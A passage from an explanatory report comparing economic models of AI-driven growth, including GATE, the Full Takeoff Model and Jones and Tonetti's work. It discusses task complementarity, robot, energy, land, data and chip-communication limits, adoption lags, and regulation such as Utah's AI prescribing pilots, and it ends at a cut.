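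If the elasticity σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the automation measured in the same data should have raised productivity by more than it actually rose. For both 0.5 and the automation estimates to be right, everything apart from automation and better machines must have lowered productivity by at least 0.9% a year since 1950, which is hard to believe. So either tasks are strong complements or ChatGPT overstated automation. GATE's default σ of 0.61 would make the gap between predicted and actual productivity growth even larger.

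Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with AI automating both production and research:

- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Automation proceeds as it has in private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration.
- **AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry.** Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is a sign that the formula has stopped describing anything real, but it does indicate a very large acceleration.)

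Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback from automation to research and back. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (g_L + x/(1 − σ))/g_Y

where g_L is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g_Y is economic growth at the start. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With g_L at 0.5%, x at 1.7% and g_Y at 3%, the historical scenario comes out at about 1 (0.95 in the full model). The computer scenario has x at 4%, which gives about 2.

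The slow scenario is therefore very close to the threshold. If σ were 0.5 and the other inputs stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3, and growth would eventually explode in that scenario too. But the next few decades might look much the same, because growth accelerates slowly at first.

### Why the two sides get such different answers

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", whereas growth in GATE takes off when AI can do 30% of tasks. Part of this disagreement comes from what they count as automation. Jones and Tonetti's measure includes everything from tractors to typewriters, and by that measure machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023. GATE starts at 10% because it counts little besides computing.

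The two scales are easier to compare by the share of remaining human work that AI takes over. Going from 10% to 30% automation in GATE means AI takes over 22% of the work people still do. The same change on Jones and Tonetti's scale is from 81% to about 85%.

The larger difference is in speed. Machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in the historical scenario and 4% in the computer scenario. In GATE, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI takes over about 21% a year when it can already do 30% of tasks, which is 12 times the historical rate.

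The elasticity matters much less than the speed of automation. Switching from 0.3 to 0.61 multiplies the ceiling's growth by only 1.8 at any given speed, if people can move. At the historical speed and with capital fixed, GATE's elasticity would give growth of under 3% a year. At GATE's speed, Jones and Tonetti's elasticity still allows about 25%. Most of the gap between the models comes from their assumptions about how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks, although the term "weak links" suggests a dispute about complementarity.

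Past automation is useful evidence about the speed of future automation, but it may be a poor guide to AI that can learn many kinds of work at once. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly from automation arriving earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. The post says growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by then, slightly above the figure in the March 2026 version of their paper.

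The speed of automation in GATE also has weak support. It depends on the assumed FLOP gap and on the assumption that more compute will automate every task at a steady rate. If AI learns cognitive tasks quickly and then stalls on physical ones, the ceiling on output stops rising at that point.

### Whether complementarity stays the same

Both sides use one fixed elasticity for all tasks and all years. In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub called this a significant limitation of GATE and thought many of its qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changes over time or differs widely across the economy. He cited a 2025 paper by Ide and Talamàs, in which the relationship between people and AI changes as AI improves. AI that does routine work makes experienced professionals more productive by freeing them to work on harder problems, but more capable AI may supervise or replace them.

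*GATE* acknowledges that a single constant ρ is too simple. It isn't clear which way a better treatment would move the results. AI that helps people with the remaining tasks would raise the ceiling on output without automating anything more. But if firms find the easy substitutions first, the tasks left may be the hardest to do without, and the ceiling would be lower than a constant ρ implies.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, gives several reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks than in their model:

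- Research in their model improves all tasks in fixed proportions. In reality, companies would have a strong incentive to direct it at the bottlenecks, where wages are highest.
- Their model has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment in AI.
- A task in their model uses either people or machines, so AI cannot make a person better at a bottleneck task.
- AI may make new ideas easier to find, which would change numbers that the model takes from past data.

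The argument about incentives is the most persuasive. If AI took over most office work, anyone who could automate nursing or construction would make a fortune. Much of the world's research would shift to those problems, so a bottleneck would be unlikely to last simply because nobody was working on it. Some bottlenecks may still be unsolvable, and the reply includes no model or estimate of how much faster growth would be.

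AI could, however, create new tasks for people. Golub gave the example of taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed. If AI creates enough such tasks, the share of tasks left to people falls more slowly than it would if the list of tasks were fixed, so the ceiling on output rises more slowly.

### Whether AI ever does the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation three ways. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the third, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport.

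Rewiring a building is a technical problem that better robots might solve, whereas professional sport needs people because audiences want to watch people. The rest of the economy would presumably continue without sport, but the formula treats both as equally essential, since output falls to zero if any fixed share of tasks goes undone. A permanent 3% of unautomated tasks would limit output severely if it consisted of repairs and medical care, but only mildly if it consisted mostly of sport and ceremonies.

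GATE assumes that AI can eventually do every task, even in runs where the planner doubts it. Its explosive growth around full automation, including in Potlogea and Ho's cautious run, is therefore no evidence that growth would be little affected if a few tasks always required humans.

In Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so early growth figures will not show which case is right. A period of explosive growth could still happen if a small share of tasks permanently required people. If AI took over 95% of people's current work within ten years, growth could reach about 30% a year during that time, even with an elasticity of 0.3. Full automation matters mainly for whether such growth could continue afterwards.

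## Limits from physical work, energy, land and data

Even if AI could do every task, an economy could run short of robots, electricity, land or training data. The FTM and GATE leave out most of these limits. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the inputs to production as capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and TFP, none of which is a natural resource. GATE has two physical limits, but one is off by default and the other takes effect only when the world has billions of times more compute than at the start of the simulation.

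| Limit | FTM | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | None, since AI takes over only cognitive tasks | None, since computation alone can replace a physical worker |
| Land and natural resources | None | Optional, off by default |
| Energy and heat | None | Ceiling of 2×10^38 FLOP a year |
| Training data | None | None |
| Moving data between chips | None | None |

### Robots

At GATE's starting prices, replacing one person at the hardest task takes 10^24 FLOP a year, which requires $1 million worth of chips. If chips and algorithms together become 1,000 times more efficient, the cost falls to $1,000. Replacing an electrician would cost more than that, because the AI also needs a robot body, and better algorithms do not make bodies cheaper.

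The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. That is one for every 720 workers worldwide. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots that year. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the yearly market at $16.7 billion, or around $30,000 per robot. Fitting a robot into a production line costs several times the robot's price, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5*, from a series on how fast an automated economy could grow.

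These prices weaken one of the simplest arguments for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workers cost $15,000 each for computation alone, which is only just cheap enough for growth of 30% a year at a saving rate of 20%. If a third of them also needed a robot costing between $30,000 and $100,000 (the higher figure is one Erdil and Besiroglu cite for welding robots), the average cost per worker would rise to between $25,000 and $48,000. By their formula, the economy would then have to save 29% to 45% of its output. Some East Asian countries have saved around 40%, so this is demanding but not impossible. A robot that works day and night could replace several people, which would bring the cost back down.

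Building enough robots would take time as well as money. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output across all types of robot doubles about every three years. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise only once new factories open. If output started at 600,000 robots a year and doubled every three years, building a billion would take about 26 years, or ten if output doubled every year. In GATE, by contrast, AI can go from doing 30% of all tasks to 45% in a single year.

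With a separate robot stock, the number of digital workers on a physical task would be the number that the chips can run or the number of robots, whichever is smaller. Until there were enough robots, physical tasks would hold back output in the same way as tasks that AI cannot do. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5* estimates that 33% of the work in the industries needed to make more robots and chips requires movement and dexterity. If the same were true of the whole economy and AI did everything else, output could rise at most 6.2-fold with GATE's default elasticity, or 2.8-fold with an elasticity of 0.3. (Both figures assume that people move to the remaining work and that ordinary capital stays fixed.)

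Companies can build more robots, so this would delay growth rather than limit it permanently. The delay might be short once robots can build robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* uses US data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its machines, and finds a doubling time of about a year. Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* reduces the doubling time to four to eight months by choosing faster production methods.

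These are closer to upper bounds on growth than to forecasts of GWP, because the economy in the calculation makes almost nothing for consumers. They also assume that machines can do all the physical work. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5* argues that clumsy hands are enough if the intelligence controlling them is good, since people with simple hook prostheses can farm and weld. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more doubtful, because human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that robots lack. About half of the manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can design tasks to avoid these difficulties. But 18% is maintenance and repair, which often takes place in cramped spaces and varies from job to job. If that work still needs people, a one-year doubling time is much too optimistic.

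### Land and other fixed inputs

In GATE's production function, the exponent on land and other fixed inputs, μ, is 0 by default, but users can raise it to 0.3. Once AI can do every task, investment can increase both work (T) and capital (K). Doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1−μ), which is 2 at the default and about 1.62 when μ is 0.3.

This shortfall grows with each doubling. Suppose investment at first adds 40% a year to the stock of machines and digital workers while 10% wears out, so the stock grows by 30%. With μ at 0.3, a stock ten times as large produces only five times as much output. Investing the same share of output then adds just 20% a year to the stock, so the stock grows by 10% and output by 7%. When the stock reaches about 100 times its original size, investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops with output at 25 times its starting level. With μ at 0.05, the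 stock could grow a trillionfold before growth stopped.

Better technology could keep growth going, but GATE holds general technology constant. With μ at 0.3, the exponents on the inputs that investment can increase add up to 0.7, just above the 0.68 required by Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth. Even GATE's strictest setting for land would therefore barely allow explosive growth in a model with general research.

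In competitive markets, μ is also the share of income that goes to the owners of the fixed input. GATE's formula keeps that share constant however scarce land becomes, which may understate how much land limits growth. Suppose landowners receive 5% of income today and the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 0.5. Once other inputs have grown 19-fold, output has grown tenfold and landowners receive half of all income. Output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. A small share today is therefore weak evidence that land will not matter later, though a 20-fold rise would still allow 11 years of growth at 30% a year.

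Land's share of income fell as economies moved from farming to industry, which is somewhat reassuring. If land became expensive again, researchers would have a strong incentive to find ways of using less of it. But nobody has seen an economy expand tenfold in a decade, so it is hard to say whether substitutes would arrive in time. Their availability also matters for wages, which Trammell and Korinek find could rise or fall under automation, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

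Erdil and Besiroglu answer the resource objection by arguing that the limits are far away. The Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about 100-fold even without more efficient use of resources, and that this would permit explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. A 100-fold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, slightly below their 30% threshold for explosive growth, so growth would have to be uneven to exceed the threshold in some years. The calculation also treats farmland and forest as available for building.

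Erdil and Besiroglu also considered a historical argument. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the beginning of agriculture, and one new bottleneck has appeared in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. At that rate, there is a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They put the true chance well below this and thought resources were unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The 40% rests on a single event, so it shouldn't count for much either way. Their physical argument is stronger, but it concerns how far output can rise much more than how fast people can build mines and power stations.

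### Electricity and chip supply

GATE's energy limit caps usable compute at 2×10^38 FLOP a year. Epoch AI assumed the same best-case chip efficiency as in its hardware ceiling, and that computing could use 1% of the heat the Earth gives off, or about 100 times the world's present energy use. If Q is the compute of all installed chips and C_L is the cap, usable compute is Q/(1 + Q/C_L). The limit therefore takes effect gradually, removing about 1% of compute when Q is 1% of the cap and half when Q equals the cap.

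The simulation starts 20 billion times below that level. This ceiling may matter late in a long simulation, but it does not affect whether there will be enough electricity this decade.

Electricity could run short much sooner. An Nvidia H100, the chip GATE bases its prices on, does about 10^15 FLOP a second and draws about 700 watts. If such chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, a three-month training run of 10^28 FLOP needs about 2 gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. A run of 10^30 FLOP, roughly what GATE requires for full automation with its default limits on algorithms and inference, needs over 200 gigawatts. That is nearly half of average US electricity use, not counting cooling or the power to run the finished model. With chips ten times as efficient and a full year for training, the same run would need about 6 gigawatts.

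GATE does not model power stations or grid connections. It can represent a shortage of them only through the rule that makes chips more expensive when the planner buys them quickly, and Epoch AI chose the numbers in that rule with chip production in mind.

A smooth price rule also leaves out sudden shocks. Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five arguments for later dates than the FTM's. One is that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy its factories. Kannegieter estimated a delay of 20 months, the time other companies would need to match TSMC's technology, and cited forecasts that put the chance of a full-scale invasion at 40% by 2035. Together these figures imply an average delay of about eight months. But 20 months is probably too short for an invasion, because other companies would have to replace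 TSMC's output as well as its technology, and new chip factories take years to build.

### Training data

Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy lists data and training environments among the FTM's omissions. GATE also omits them. In standard training, compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the amount of data. If developers increase parameters and data by the same factor, a run of 10^30 FLOP needs about 140 times as much data as GATE's starting run.

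Kannegieter cited a 2022 estimate that high-quality text might run out by 2026, and warned that AI-written text would spoil what remained. In experiments, models trained on the output of other models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data. Developers have since used more synthetic data and trial-and-error training, and progress on most of Epoch AI's capability measures has sped up. A shortage of human text has evidently not stopped progress so far, at least in work such as programming, where a computer can check the result.

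Training data is harder to get for physical work. The web contains little record of how much force a hand applies, so developers often have people steer a robot through a task many times and train a model to imitate them. Simulations are cheaper, but many are not realistic enough for handling objects. Kannegieter named robotics and specialised knowledge as areas where good data is still scarce, and *GATE* warns that data from physical experiments can be especially expensive. Working robots would produce more data, so the shortages of robots and data might ease together after a slow start.

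Kannegieter also argued that scaling up 2020-era models would not give them abstract reasoning. This argument relied on results such as GPT-4 solving 33% of a set of puzzles on which people scored 91%. It is much weaker now that leading models complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day.

Kannegieter expected automation to add less to GDP than Davidson assumed, partly because displaced workers may not find equally productive jobs. Kannegieter also thought that competing companies and countries would duplicate more of each other's research. Lowering the FTM's exponent on research effort from 0.7 to 0.1 to account for this duplication delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter objected that using AI to make each researcher twice as fast should not carry the same penalty as doubling the number of researchers. This seems right for AI assistants, but less so for large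 numbers of AI systems doing research independently.

### Moving data between chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run can get before this exchange slows it down, in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*.

AI computation consists mostly of multiplying matrices. Each multiplication can be pictured as a solid block divided among the chips. The arithmetic a chip does is proportional to the volume of its piece, while the data it exchanges is proportional to the surface area. With eight times as many chips, each piece is half as long on every side, so a chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but exchanges a quarter of the data. Each operation therefore involves twice as much data movement, and with enough chips, they spend much of their time waiting for data.

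Delays in sending signals set a stricter limit. Batches of training examples are processed one after another, and each batch passes through the model's layers in order. Each step takes some minimum time however many chips are used, which limits the number of steps in a training run.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a three-month run with technology like the H100 starts to lose efficiency at about 10^28 FLOP. Specialised high-speed connections might raise that point by up to two orders of magnitude, to about 10^30, but runs above 10^31 are infeasible. Going further would take much larger batches, or wider models with fewer layers, and either could be hard to achieve. These results are theoretical, because a direct test would need millions of chips. At the recent growth rate of 3.6 times a year, the largest runs would reach 10^28 FLOP around the end of 2027.

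The limit rules out part of GATE's range for the training requirement. With the default limits on algorithms and inference, a physical run of 10^31 FLOP can meet a requirement of at most 10^37.5. GATE's default requirement of 10^36.5 is below this maximum, but its range extends to 10^41. At the upper end, full automation would be impossible without better algorithms than GATE allows by default, or new ways to train across many chips.

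Longer runs would help, since a year of training allows at least four times as much computation as three months. Training by trial and error may also be less affected, because separate groups of chips can generate attempts independently and exchange results less often.

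## Adoption delays and regulation between AI capability and output

A hospital with all the chips and robots it needs may still not use AI, because its staff have not reorganised their work or because the law requires a doctor's signature. The FTM and GATE have no equation for either cause of delay. In both models, output responds almost as soon as AI becomes capable of a task and there is enough compute to run it.

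### What the models count as automated

In GATE, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is capable of it and the task is worth the compute to the planner. Users can make investors more cautious or stop displaced workers from changing tasks, but no setting delays adoption. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that critics have raised this omission. In a note to their growth results, they explain that full automation means AI can do every task, whether or not anyone uses it for all of them. Even if everything else in GATE were right, growth of 20% a year would therefore arrive some time after AI could do 30% of tasks.

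Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* includes part of the adoption delay in its definition of what AI can "readily" do. A task qualifies if the necessary workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could make them within a year if they made this a priority. Tasks that need longer preparation do not count, however good AI is at them. But many organisations will have other priorities, and Davidson says his economic measures leave out several possible delays, including regulation. He trusts his forecasts of what AI can do more than his forecasts of GDP.

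### What a lag does to growth and revenue

Suppose AI can do 10% of all tasks and firms already use it for all of those. A new system then raises the share it can do to 50%, and each year firms close a fifth of the remaining gap. After t years, the share of tasks for which they use AI is

50% − 40% × 0.8^t

The table combines this with the ceiling on output from GATE's default elasticity, again assuming that people move to the remaining tasks and ordinary capital stays fixed.

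| Years after the jump | Tasks AI can do | Tasks firms use it for | Ceiling on output (start = 1) | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 1.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 24% | 1.3 | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 37% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 46% | 2.3 | 3% |

With no lag, the ceiling would rise 2.6-fold at once. The lag spreads most of that rise over ten years.

The adoption lag also cuts revenue. With world wages at about $50 trillion a year, AI would do an extra $100 trillion worth of work over the first five years if adoption were immediate, and $46 trillion with the lag. AI companies would collect only part of either sum, but the lag would leave them less than half as much to spend on the next round of chips.

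How much this slows investment depends on who is investing. At GATE's 5% discount rate, a permanent gain that arrives on this schedule keeps 84% of its present value, so a far-sighted planner would cut back only a little. The cut would be somewhat larger for GATE's planner, who also values consumption less when people are richer. A company that pays for chips out of this year's revenue, or has to repay lenders in three years, would cut back much more.

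The example assumes a single jump in capability. If AI keeps improving, such a lag delays explosive growth but doesn't prevent it. Suppose AI becomes able to do another 15% of tasks each year, the pace GATE's defaults imply given recent compute trends. After six years it can do every task, and firms use it for 56% of them. From then on, firms automate a fifth of the remaining human work each year, which raises the ceiling on output by 45% a year, or 23% with an elasticity of 0.3.

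A much longer lag would prevent explosive growth. With GATE's elasticity and capital fixed, growth stays below 30% if firms take more than about four and a half years to adopt half of what is available. If they take 20 years, growth is about 6%. The length of the lag therefore matters as much as many of the numbers that the modellers calibrated carefully.

### Growth models that include a lag

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, built a lag into a simple growth model for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In the model, machines take over tasks along an S-shaped curve lasting 15 years, and growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. The 15 years include roughly a decade for slower changes such as construction, regulation and reorganising firms. By the model's equations, income at the end of those 15 years is 3.7 times its starting level. If the transition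 took only five years, growth would still end up at 18%, but income would be 9.4 times its starting level by the same date.

The model mainly compares a poorer country that adopts AI D years late with the same country adopting it at once. The late adopter ends up growing just as fast, but its income stays lower by a factor of e^(B×D), where B is the extra growth that AI eventually brings. If B is 16 percentage points, a five-year lag divides income by 2.2, a ten-year lag by five, and a 20-year lag by almost 25.

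The model gives only limited evidence about a worldwide lag. Its 18% figure comes from Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, so it is not independent evidence for fast growth. Technology in the model also improves at the same pace however late the poorer country adopts it. If every country adopted AI late, AI companies would earn less and the technology would probably improve more slowly.

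*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) suggests an equation of the same form as the worked example for countries that import AI. In this equation, AI's effectiveness in a country closes a fraction of the gap to the highest level in the world each year, and the fraction is larger in countries that trade more or have more suitable skills.

Fast adoption can also do harm. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy with limited retraining places, where displaced workers queue and some give up looking for work. Shortening the transition by 70% raises the share who leave the labour force persistently from 8% to 26%. The faster transition increases market output only if full adoption still offers a productivity gain of at least 12%, and increases welfare only if the gain is at least 7.2%. The modest effects many economists expect may not reach these thresholds,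 but the gains in GATE easily exceed them.

### How long earlier technologies took

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Many owners began by replacing a steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the factory to suit the flow of work. This often meant a new building, which owners were slow to pay for while the old one still worked.

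Other technologies have also taken decades to spread. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found in 2010 that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) reports later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that the internet reached poor countries only about six years after rich ones, but that the gap in how heavily countries use a technology once it arrives has been widening.

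This distinction between arrival and heavy use matters a lot for AI. A new model can reach users around the world on the day of its release, so the arrival lag is close to zero. In GATE, however, AI has to take over the task, which is much harder.

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Firms adopting a new technology spend heavily on training, new processes and data, most of which statisticians do not count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the firms benefit from that spending. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper. They estimated that correcting for such spending related to computers and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level in 2017. Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI adoption are thus poor evidence of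 how large the eventual gains will be.

### How much firms use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% did so by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, which produced higher figures. On that question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six recent surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 21% to 28% for those with fewer than 100. (The title refers to an executive order that made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the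 question from 19 October, so later answers may not be comparable.)

Other measures of adoption are higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, but its data cover only customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, and they may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

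These numbers include any firm that uses AI at all, which is a very low standard. In the Census figures, the share of firms that do not use AI fell by about 9% in 11 months. That is half the speed in the worked example, even though starting to use AI is a much easier step than handing over whole tasks. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week.

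The reported effects are correspondingly small. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three, or less than half a percent a year. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked firms about employment between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no effect from AI, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% reported a decrease. Two years earlier, 5.4% had reported an effect when only about 5% were using AI, so some of these answers are probably noise.

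A 2025 paper by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours, which are more reliable than opinions. Users of AI chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time, but the chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out average effects above 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI could work on long tasks by itself. A 2025 review, *AI and jobs*, also finds sizeable gains in experiments but modest ones in national data, and attributes the difference to slow organisational change and uneven adoption.

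A simpler explanation also fits the evidence. Experiments usually test tasks that suit AI, while people's jobs also include many tasks that do not. Adoption surveys cannot show whether adoption is slow even though AI is capable, or sensibly limited because AI is still unreliable at much of the work. Only the first is a lag as defined in the worked example. If the second is true, the models overstate what AI can do at a given level of compute.

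### When the law keeps automation at zero

Unlike a slow rollout, regulation can block automation of a task completely. If only a licensed person may do the task, none of it is automated, however capable AI becomes, until officials or legislators change the rule.

Utah provided an example in October 2026, when it let an AI from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in Becker's Hospital Review that the service starts at $4.99 a month. The scope is narrow. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can treat only adults without severe acne, and only with creams and similar products from approved treatment plans. The pilot has three stages:

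- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
- In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

In the first stage the AI saves the physician very little time, so a model should count the task as barely automated. Yet Nolla Health says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. By the company's own figures, permission and proof were bigger obstacles than capability.

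Each further step needs a separate decision. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, can be extended at most twice, and must also be signed by the profession's regulator. A company that misses a safety benchmark cannot move to the next stage. Every prescription still carries a licensed physician's name, and patients can still sue as before.

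An earlier Utah pilot shows how slow adoption can be. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, a simpler job than writing new ones. About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state medical board signed a letter of concern, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state later raised the requirement for reaching the next phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 within each group of medicines.

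Liability is another obstacle. Health law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet settled whether the company behind an AI is responsible for its prescribing errors. A state also cannot waive federal law, and law professor Sara Gerke, quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needs federal approval.

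How much such rules limit growth depends on how much work they cover and for how long. With GATE's default elasticity and capital fixed, output could still grow 45-fold if the law permanently reserved 10% of tasks for people, but only about threefold if it reserved half. Latham-Proença models regulation and other obstacles as a cap on the share of human work that machines eventually take over. A 50% cap reduces final growth from 18% to 7.7% a year. Because the model's elasticity is 1, reserved tasks slow growth but never stop it.

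Regulators also respond to what AI can do. Good results in Utah would make wider approval easier, and companies will lobby harder against a rule the more money it costs them. A serious accident could have the opposite effect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the uncertain strength of regulation as one reason not to be highly confident in explosive growth, though they do not think regulation decisively rules it out.

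### Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. People and institutions have to change their habits before a technology transforms the economy, and in their view this happens at a human pace. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also need evidence that a system is safe, which takes time to collect. They expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades. They discount the rapid growth in user numbers because many people use AI only lightly, and the 1.5 hours a week in the executive survey supports this point.

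*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out this position alongside the main alternative, that sufficiently capable AI could overcome its own deployment bottlenecks. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI that can do a manager's or engineer's job could study how a firm works, write the connecting software and train the staff. If so, past adoption lags would be a poor guide to the future. This is plausible for office work, where much of the delay consists of tasks that AI could do, but less so for licensing, since an AI cannot grant itself a licence. Today's data provide little evidence either way, because the argument concerns systems more capable than those firms have been using.

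Davidson notes that if adoption delays shorten as AI improves, the economic transition will be faster than the growth in capability. In the example where AI gains 15% of tasks a year, firms have a backlog of 44% of all tasks after six years. If AI helped them clear half of that backlog in the following year, the ceiling on output would triple, although there might not be enough chips to reach it. Several years of disappointing growth would therefore not rule out a sudden acceleration later.

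Another reply is that software spreads faster than machinery. Firms could subscribe to a chatbot without building anything first, and the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose from very little to over half in under four years. Electric motors took about 40 years to reach half of factory power. But this comparison overstates how much faster AI has spread, because a firm with one subscription counts as an adopter, whereas David measured how much of the work the motors did.

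Competition could also shorten the lag. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start, and slower rivals then have to copy it or lose customers. The executive survey found higher AI use at younger and more productive firms, which is consistent with this argument. But competitive pressure is weak where customers cannot easily switch or where entry requires a licence, as in much of health care, education and government. Those sectors are large enough to hold back total output if tasks are strong complements.

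The most important reply for the FTM is that AI companies can use their own systems first. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says he does not expect regulation or the work of integrating AI to cause large delays in AI research or chip manufacturing. This looks right for research, since no licensing board has to approve an AI that writes code for its own developer. It is less clear for chip manufacturing, because new factories need permits and take years to build.

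Capability could therefore keep rising quickly while most of the economy adopts AI slowly. Slow adoption would at first have little effect on the FTM's inner loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. But AI companies have so far relied on investors to pay for chips, and those investors expect much larger revenues soon. They might tolerate a lag of two or three years, but a lag of about 40 years, like that of the electric motor, would probably worry them.

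## Whether one production function can describe a transformed economy

GATE calculates how much the economy can produce with a formula that uses the same exponents in every simulated year, 0.65 for total work and 0.35 for ordinary capital. These roughly match how income is divided between labour and capital today, when people do most of the work. If output grew 30% a year, it would increase about 700-fold in 25 years, and the formula would have to stay accurate throughout.

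*GATE* acknowledges that its production function allows only limited flexibility in how labour, capital and natural resources combine, and that the model ignores how people change what they buy as they get richer. But economists were already disputing in the 1950s whether such a function can describe even an ordinary economy.

### Adding up different machines

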